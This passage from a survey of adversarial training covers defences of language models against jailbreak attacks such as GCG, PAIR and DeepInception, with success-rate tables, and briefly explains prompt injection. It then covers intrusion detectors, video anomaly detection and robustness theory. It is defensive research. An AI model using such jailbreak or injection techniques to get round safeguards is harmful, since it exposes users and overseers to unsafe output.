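| with CAT | 100% | 5.8 | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 7.3 | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| with CAT | 99% | 5.5 | 5% | 0% | 10% |
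| R2D2 | 42.5% | 5.7 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Robustness to embedding changes carried over well to GCG and AutoDAN but unevenly to PAIR, where CAT helped Zephyr a great deal but did not help Phi-3. Each percentage is based on only 40 requests and so should be a multiple of 2.5%, which means the 99% must be an error. The paper's text also gives R2D2's PAIR figure as 40%, not 60%.

The perturbations seem to cause the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained another model, Gemma, with CAPO but without the perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. Embedding changes of unlimited size broke every trained model, as expected if the gradients are informative.

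#### Training on perturbed activations

*Latent adversarial training* applies the same idea deeper inside the model. If f is the part of the model before some layer and g is the rest, the objective is

min over θ, max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

Here x is a harmful request, y is a harmless reply and ỹ is a harmful one. The attack δ alters the model's internal values to favour the harmful reply, and training teaches the model to give the harmless one anyway. In a version described in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), PGD takes 16 steps and alters the values at the embeddings and at three later layers. Many different prompts might produce similar internal values, so this training could in principle cover attacks whose wording is completely different.

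In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri and Guo (2024) aimed the perturbations at specific harmful replies, while those in earlier versions of the method were meant only to disrupt good behaviour. They report more robustness to jailbreaks than R2D2, with orders of magnitude less computation.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ran CAT on six models and tested each on 100 harmful requests. One of the attacks, DeepInception, uses a prompt template written by people. They measured usefulness as the share of a model's answers that a judge model preferred to an older model's, so 50% means equal quality. Each cell gives the figures before and after CAT.

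| Model | GCG success | Human-written template | PAIR success | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 39.8% → 5.8% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 49.8% → 1.0% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 30.8% → 8.0% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 37.6% → 0.0% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
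| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 58.5% → 0.2% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 15.4% → 0.2% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

Robustness seems to transfer to unseen attacks much better here than it does between norms on images. The human-written template almost stopped working, although training had included no human-written attacks. This is probably because the attacks all aim to elicit the same kinds of harmful content, and a model can learn to refuse that content however the request is worded. An image classifier has no equivalent option, because it must still tell ten or a thousand classes apart.

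But average usefulness also fell, from 83% to 47%. Mistral-7B had some of the lowest attack success rates and by far the worst answers, so some of its apparent robustness may just come from being less capable or refusing more requests in general.

Fu and Wang propose a remedy, ER-CAT, which penalizes uneven singular values in the embedding matrix (the factors by which it stretches different directions). For Vicuna, ER-CAT raised the preference figure from 36.7% to 65.1%, but GCG's success rate also rose, from 12.6% to 16.4%. For Llama-3.1, the preference figure fell to 29.7%. It is doubtful that the penalty caused the gains, because ER-CAT also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which by itself should favour usefulness, and changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect.

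They derived the penalty from a theory of why embedding training protects against changes to the input. In a simplified transformer whose prompt consists of N worked examples, an attacker changes the last M examples by up to ρ each. Apart from constants, the worst-case error is at most

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The σᵢ are the singular values, σ_min is the smallest, and ε is the embedding budget used in training. If every singular value is 1, raising ε from 0.5 to 2 makes this expression 16 times smaller. The reason is simple in a linear model, where an input change of size ρ moves the embedding by at most the largest singular value times ρ. If ε is at least that large, training has already covered the change. Changing a real token moves the embedding much further than this, and a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, so the theory only partly explains the results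 on chat models.

According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the 2025 method MixAT adds some token attacks to embedding training and takes about as long as CAT. Another 2025 result suggests that training on short added strings protects against much longer ones, up to a length that grows roughly as the square of the training strings' length.

Embedding training did worse against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task. *SecPO* (2026) reports six attempts to improve a Llama-3.1-8B defence with embedding attacks, none of which balanced security and usefulness better than training on a fixed set of written attacks. In one attempt, raising the number of attack steps from five to ten lowered attack success only from 3.3% to 2.2%. Accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test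 of knowledge and reasoning, and from 83.0% to 69.7% on school mathematics problems. Stronger training attacks on images also had diminishing returns, but the loss of ability was much steeper here.

### Network intrusion detection

Intrusion detectors classify records of network traffic as normal or malicious. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on a dataset of 6.3 million records. Alatawi used eight attack methods to alter malicious records so that one neural network would classify them as normal, then tried the altered records on all the detectors.

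Retraining the detectors on altered records cut the average attack success rate from 56% to 25%. The paper's abstract gives the starting rate as 41%, but the detection rates in its tables are consistent with 56%. The gains varied by attack. After training, PGD succeeded on 5% of records and FGSM on 3%, but ZOO, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs, succeeded on 44%. CW∞, which searches for small changes, succeeded on 39%, compared with 9% against ensembles of detectors without adversarial training.

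All eight methods were in the training data, so these weak spots involve attacks the detectors had already seen. The experiment does not show how the detectors would handle a new method.

The retrained detectors also had a third class, "adversarial", for altered records, while the original ones classified records only as "normal" or "attack". A detector could do well by recognizing traces of the attack software, without getting better at detecting malicious traffic. Such traces were plentiful, since a separate classifier could identify with 97% accuracy which of the eight methods had altered a record. An attacker who designed new records against the retrained detectors might avoid leaving these traces.

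Another difference from adversarial training on images is that the altered records were fixed, while PGD training generates new examples against the current model at every step. The fall from 0.56 to 0.25 is good evidence that detectors can learn to catch known alterations, but it isn't comparable to a robust accuracy. The overall scores also don't show how training affected accuracy on ordinary traffic. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.82, but the test sets included altered records, and the first figure covers two classes while the second covers three.

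Alatawi notes that the attacks changed the numerical records, not the traffic itself. Some altered records may describe traffic that nobody could actually send.

### Video anomaly detection

Video is much closer to the image case, since the attacker again changes pixel values within a norm bound. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector that scores how unusual each part of a surveillance video is. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that an abnormal frame scores higher than a normal one, so guessing gives 50%. The table compares the same detector with and without adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255.

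| Dataset | Standard, clean | Standard, under PGD | PGD-trained, clean | PGD-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 98.6% | 8.0% | 97.1% | 81.3% |
| ShanghaiTech | 97.4% | 5.4% | 89.5% | 87.1% |
| TAD | 93.4% | 7.4% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
| UCF-Crime | 87.8% | 9.3% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| MSAD | 86.3% | 8.6% | 78.9% | 76.2% |

Adversarial training lowered performance on clean video by between 1.5 and 8.3 points and raised performance under attack by about 70 points. A TRADES version kept more clean performance but was less robust, as on images. Two gradient-free attacks did less damage than PGD, so there was no obvious sign of gradient masking.

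The strength of the training attack mattered here too. The datasets label whole videos, and a common approach scores a video by its most suspicious segment. The gradient reaches only that segment, so the attack leaves the others almost untouched. Training on this weak attack gave an AUROC of 37.1% under PGD on ShanghaiTech. Nafez and colleagues reached 87.1% by attacking every segment during training, using labels estimated by an earlier model and artificial anomalies placed at known positions.

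Adversarial training protected only partly against an unseen norm. On ShanghaiTech, AUROC was 84.5% under ℓ2 changes of up to 32/255 and 70.4% under changes of up to 64/255 (about 0.25). The ℓ∞ budget used in training allows changes to a single frame with an ℓ2 length of about 0.76. The ℓ2 attack therefore did more harm than the ℓ∞ attack with a shorter change, presumably by concentrating it on fewer pixels.

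Video models seem to tolerate only much smaller perturbations during adversarial training than image classifiers do. Even with correct labels for every frame, raising the perturbation budget from 0.5/255 to 1/255 lowered clean AUROC on ShanghaiTech from 95.4% to 68.1%, and AUROC under the original attack from 90.1% to 26.1%.

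## Mathematical models of the two trade-offs

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and often protects poorly against unseen attacks, but experiments alone can't show whether a better method would avoid these problems. Theorists therefore study artificial data so simple that they can calculate the best accuracy any classifier could reach. In the best-known model, both trade-offs are unavoidable, though researchers disagree about how closely photographs resemble its data.

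### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, introduced this model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, still uses a version of it to illustrate the trade-off. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
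- Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, the strong feature is right 95% of the time, while a single weak feature matches the label's sign only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√900, or 0.033, so its mean of 0.1 is three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average is therefore right 99.87% of the time.

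An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 towards the wrong label. The shift is small compared with the noise in each feature, but it moves the mean from 0.1 to −0.1, so the average of the weak features gives the right label only 0.13% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

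No combination of the features escapes this choice. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the ℓ∞ budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The proof rests on inputs where the strong feature points to one label and the weak features come from the distribution for the other. These make up 5% of clean inputs, where the weak features are right, and 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. A classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to treat them alike. If it follows the strong feature in half of these cases, it gains 47.5 points of robust accuracy and loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy. This trade-off applies to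 every classifier, however much data it is trained on.

Adversarial training resolves the conflict by dropping the weak features. In a linear classifier, each unit of weight on a weak feature raises the score of the correct label by η on average, but the attacker can lower it by ε. The feature is worth using only if η is larger than ε. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same threshold in linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

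### Conflicts between attack types

In the same distribution, robustness to one attack can exclude robustness to another. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can use it all to change the strong feature from +1 to −1. The same budget lowers the average of the 900 weak features by only 0.002 when spread over them. The table gives the accuracy of three rules.

| Rule | Clean | ℓ∞ changes of 0.2 | ℓ1 changes of 2 |
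|---|---|---|---|
| Average the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.83% |
| Use only the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Always answer +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can have an average error below one half over these two attacks, so none does better than always giving the same answer. The ℓ∞ attack reverses the weak features, and the ℓ1 attack reverses the strong one. Inputs labelled +1 after the ℓ∞ attack are therefore indistinguishable from inputs labelled −1 after the ℓ1 attack, because in both groups the strong feature is usually +1 and the weak features have a mean of −0.1. Any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other, so the accuracies under the two attacks can't add up to more than 100%.

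The conflict depends on the budgets. If the ℓ∞ budget is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the averaging rule keeps 93% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 99.8% under ℓ1 attacks.

A guarantee for one norm can carry over to another if the attack budget is rescaled. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends its results from ℓ2 to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ this way, rescaling the budget by up to √d, where d is the input dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so a guarantee for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of only up to about 2.3/255. The usual ℓ∞ budget is more than three times as large.

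#### Rotations

For rotations and small shifts, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions. For shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N is 49. They add noise to the strong feature so that its value no longer identifies it.

A classifier can resist these moves by ignoring all 49 positions and averaging the remaining weak features, but then an ℓ∞ attack defeats it. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the ℓ∞ attack but can't find that feature after a move, because one value near +1 or −1 doesn't stand out among 48 noisy ones.

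With at least 200 weak features and η = 2/√d, one classifier has less than 10% error under the ℓ∞ attack and another has less than 10% error under the moves. But Tramèr and Boneh numerically estimate that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% over the two. This lower bound approaches 50% as the number of positions grows.

#### Combined attacks

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that an attacker gains nothing by mixing two norms against a linear classifier, whatever the data. But mixing rotations with ℓ∞ changes can do more damage than either attack alone, even to a linear classifier.

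Nonlinear classifiers lack this protection against mixed norms. In one version of the model, η is 2/√d, the strong feature is right 97.7% of the time, and the attacker can use either ℓ∞ changes of 3/√d or ℓ1 changes of 3. A classifier that adds three times the sign of the strong feature to a weighted sum of the weak features keeps at least 65% accuracy. Using only the sign limits the effect of a large change to one feature.

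But an attacker can use two-thirds of the ℓ∞ budget and one-third of the ℓ1 budget on the same input. The ℓ∞ change moves the mean of every weak feature to zero, and the ℓ1 change sets the strong feature to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks by only three points, so these networks were closer to the linear case.

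### Are the classes far enough apart?

If pictures of cats and dogs were so similar that an attacker could turn one into the other within the budget, a trade-off between accuracy and robustness would be inevitable. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as dogs and birds.

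| Dataset | Closest test and training image | Closest training images | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The figures exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance is more than twice the budget, and would still be at the more common budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for Restricted ImageNet.

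Yang and colleagues proved that if all inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under every change smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible example. If CIFAR-10's classes are really 0.212 apart, an image changed by 0.031 is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They also objected that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model overlap, because normal distributions have no outer limit.

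This argument's weak point is that it relies on distances measured in finite samples. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the same test. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any feature, which is nearly always large when there are 900 noisy features. In the worked example, the closest pair with different labels among 50,000 inputs would almost certainly be more than 3 apart, while the attack budget is 0.2. Some function therefore classifies all 50,000 correctly under attack, even though no function can do this for new inputs.

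Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than the full distribution, but argue that close pairs must at least be rare because none appear in the test sets. A test set drawn from the artificial distribution would also contain no close pairs, so separated samples are poor evidence against an unavoidable trade-off, even though overlapping samples would have been good evidence for one.

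Human vision is better evidence that a robust classifier exists, because people mostly give the same answer when an image changes slightly. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. So human vision may show only that a classifier can be robust and fairly accurate, not that it can be as accurate as the best standard network.

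#### How far the boundary has to move

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the most accurate classifier for clean data with the one most robust to attacks of budget ε, allowing decision boundaries of any shape. Under some conditions on the data, the robust boundary stays within a constant times ε of the most accurate boundary if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. In the earlier one-input model of an easy and a hard class, for example, a budget of 0.1 moves the best cutoff by 0.05 and a budget of 1 moves it by 0.58.

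Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' result as being about linear classifiers, although its proof covers every classifier. The two results are still compatible, because the new bound is not very informative unless the budget is small, while the older theorem applies only when the budget is at least twice the strength of the weak features.

The bound is also hard to apply to images. It limits a distance rather than a loss of accuracy, and for smooth boundaries the constant grows in proportion to the input dimension d. With finite data, the proof requires more than (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, which for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is a number with more than 6,900 digits.

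A classifier's flexibility also matters in practice. Morris and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that a simple classifier has to give up accuracy to become robust, while a more complex one would not. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that a wider CIFAR-10 network lost less clean accuracy. But networks can represent very complicated functions, so a lack of flexibility is unlikely to explain all the clean accuracy that large ones lose.

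### Limited data

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists and the model can represent it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, uses linear regression to explain how. The model predicts a number from three inputs, and the true weights are (1, 0, 1).

Suppose the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with the correct answer 1. Many weights fit this example, and training picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Adding a second example, (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has moved closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved from its true value of 0 to 0.5.

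Whether the model improves depends on how much each input varies in new data. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. The added example is correct, but it makes the predictions worse because the fitting method favors small weights and so spreads the correction over the wrong inputs. Adversarial training adds many altered copies with correct labels, which can have the same effect. The problem disappears once the data determine all the weights.

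*Robust self-training*, which Carmon and colleagues used with unlabelled photographs, requires a model to stay close to a standard model's labels while giving the same answer to every altered copy of an input. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression, with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the resulting model's clean error is never higher than the standard model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

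On CIFAR-10, self-training with half a million unlabelled photographs raised a PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. A standard network's clean accuracy was 95.2% without the extra photographs and 96.4% with them. The extra data therefore reduced the gap in clean accuracy between the two networks from 7.9 to 4.6 percentage points.

#### Does more data always help?

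The evidence on sample size seems contradictory. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 narrowed with more training images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when there were many.

Both patterns appear in a 2020 model by Min and colleagues, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss. When the perturbations are small, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero, but it remains even with unlimited data if they are large enough to change the correct answer.

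*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a task from examples in their input. For data from normal distributions, adversarial training lowers their clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in one special case.

The trade-off also depends on how hard the training examples are. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) models hard examples as ones whose useful feature is weaker than the attack budget. Training on more of them raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. The attacker can reverse such a feature, so the attack does more damage when the classifier relies on it more.

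### Fragile features in real networks

The model of Tsipras and colleagues is relevant to photographs only if real networks rely on features like its weak ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as useful if it agrees with the label on average, and as robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

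useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

In the worked example, the ℓ∞ attack lowers the strong feature's average from 0.9 to 0.7. It lowers a weak feature's average from 0.1 to −0.1, so the weak feature is useful but fragile.

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

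1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose another class, such as "ship".
2. Alter the image slightly until a standard network classifies it as a ship. A person still sees a cat.
3. Label the altered image "ship" and add it to the new training set.
4. Train a new network on this set, and test it on unaltered images with their ordinary labels.

In one version, each image got a new class chosen at random. In another, every image of a class got the same wrong label, so all the cat images might be labelled as ships.

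| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Same new label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. A network that had learned what people see in those images would classify every cat as a ship and get almost every image wrong. Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, so the 43.7% must come from the tiny alterations, which contain patterns that also occur in real ships. The first version is slightly weaker evidence because some visible features of the new class may leak into the altered images. Ilyas and colleagues cite a test by Gabriel Goh in which this leakage accounted for a small amount of accuracy.

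They also calculated how training against ℓ2 attacks treats fragile features when each class follows a normal distribution. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, the trained classifier behaves as if a feature with variance s had the variance

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ depends on the budget. If λ is 10, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19 and a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.14. When the features are independent, the classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. The noisy feature therefore loses about a sixth of its weight, and the precise one loses more than nine-tenths. Precise features are the most informative on clean data, but a small change can easily reverse them.

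#### Limits of the explanation

Some adversarial examples don't use fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed such examples and that a network can't learn to classify real images from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

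The experiment also doesn't prove that accuracy requires fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues describe data for which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Their results support the mechanism in Tsipras and colleagues' model, but not its conclusion that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

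Giving up some features may even help if they are misleading. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) analyses data in which an irrelevant feature correlates with the label. When the correlation is moderate, training with ℓ∞ perturbations can make the classifier more reliable on data where the correlation no longer holds. When the correlation is very strong, it can still do so if the relevant feature separates the classes well.

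### Comparing the models with the measurements

In the feature model, clean accuracy falls as the budget grows because a larger budget makes more features unusable. Tsipras and colleagues measured this fall on CIFAR-10, from 92.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training to 89.6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Compared with fully adversarial training at 8/255, making half of each training batch clean raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%, which is the kind of exchange the model predicts.

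The limited-data explanation explains why extra training images raise clean and robust accuracy together, as in the experiments with generated pictures, but the fragile-features explanation does not. The most robust vision transformer on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 95.8% clean accuracy, and the best standard models have over 99%. If fragile features are indispensable on CIFAR-10, they probably add only a few points of clean accuracy.

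The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts. Its accuracy under a grid search over rotations and shifts rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and its clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Evidently, the features that survive rotation are enough to classify these images accurately.

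Part of the loss in clean accuracy also comes from poor generalization, which better regularization can reduce. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised clean accuracy by less than a percentage point, to 86.4%, about seven points below standard training.

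The conflict between attack types is much milder in real networks than in the theorem. In the artificial model, accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks add up to at most 100%, but they added up to 128% for Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 network. The attack budgets may have been too small to produce the full conflict, or photographs may contain features that resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh warn that the model's distributions are much simpler than real data.

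Rankings of published models also suggest a conflict between robustness under different norms. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) found an ℓ∞-trained defence that ranked first under ℓ∞ attacks but in the bottom half under the other norms. Three ImageNet models, however, ranked near the top under all four norms tested. A high rank doesn't mean high accuracy, so some conflict could remain even in those models.

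None of these theorems explains why the failures are so one-sided. ℓ∞-trained networks are weak against ℓ1 attacks, as the model predicts, and Talluri found that they were consistently weakest against ℓ1. But the model also predicts that ℓ1-trained networks fail under ℓ∞ attacks, and the one Tramèr and Boneh trained on CIFAR-10 kept 53% accuracy.
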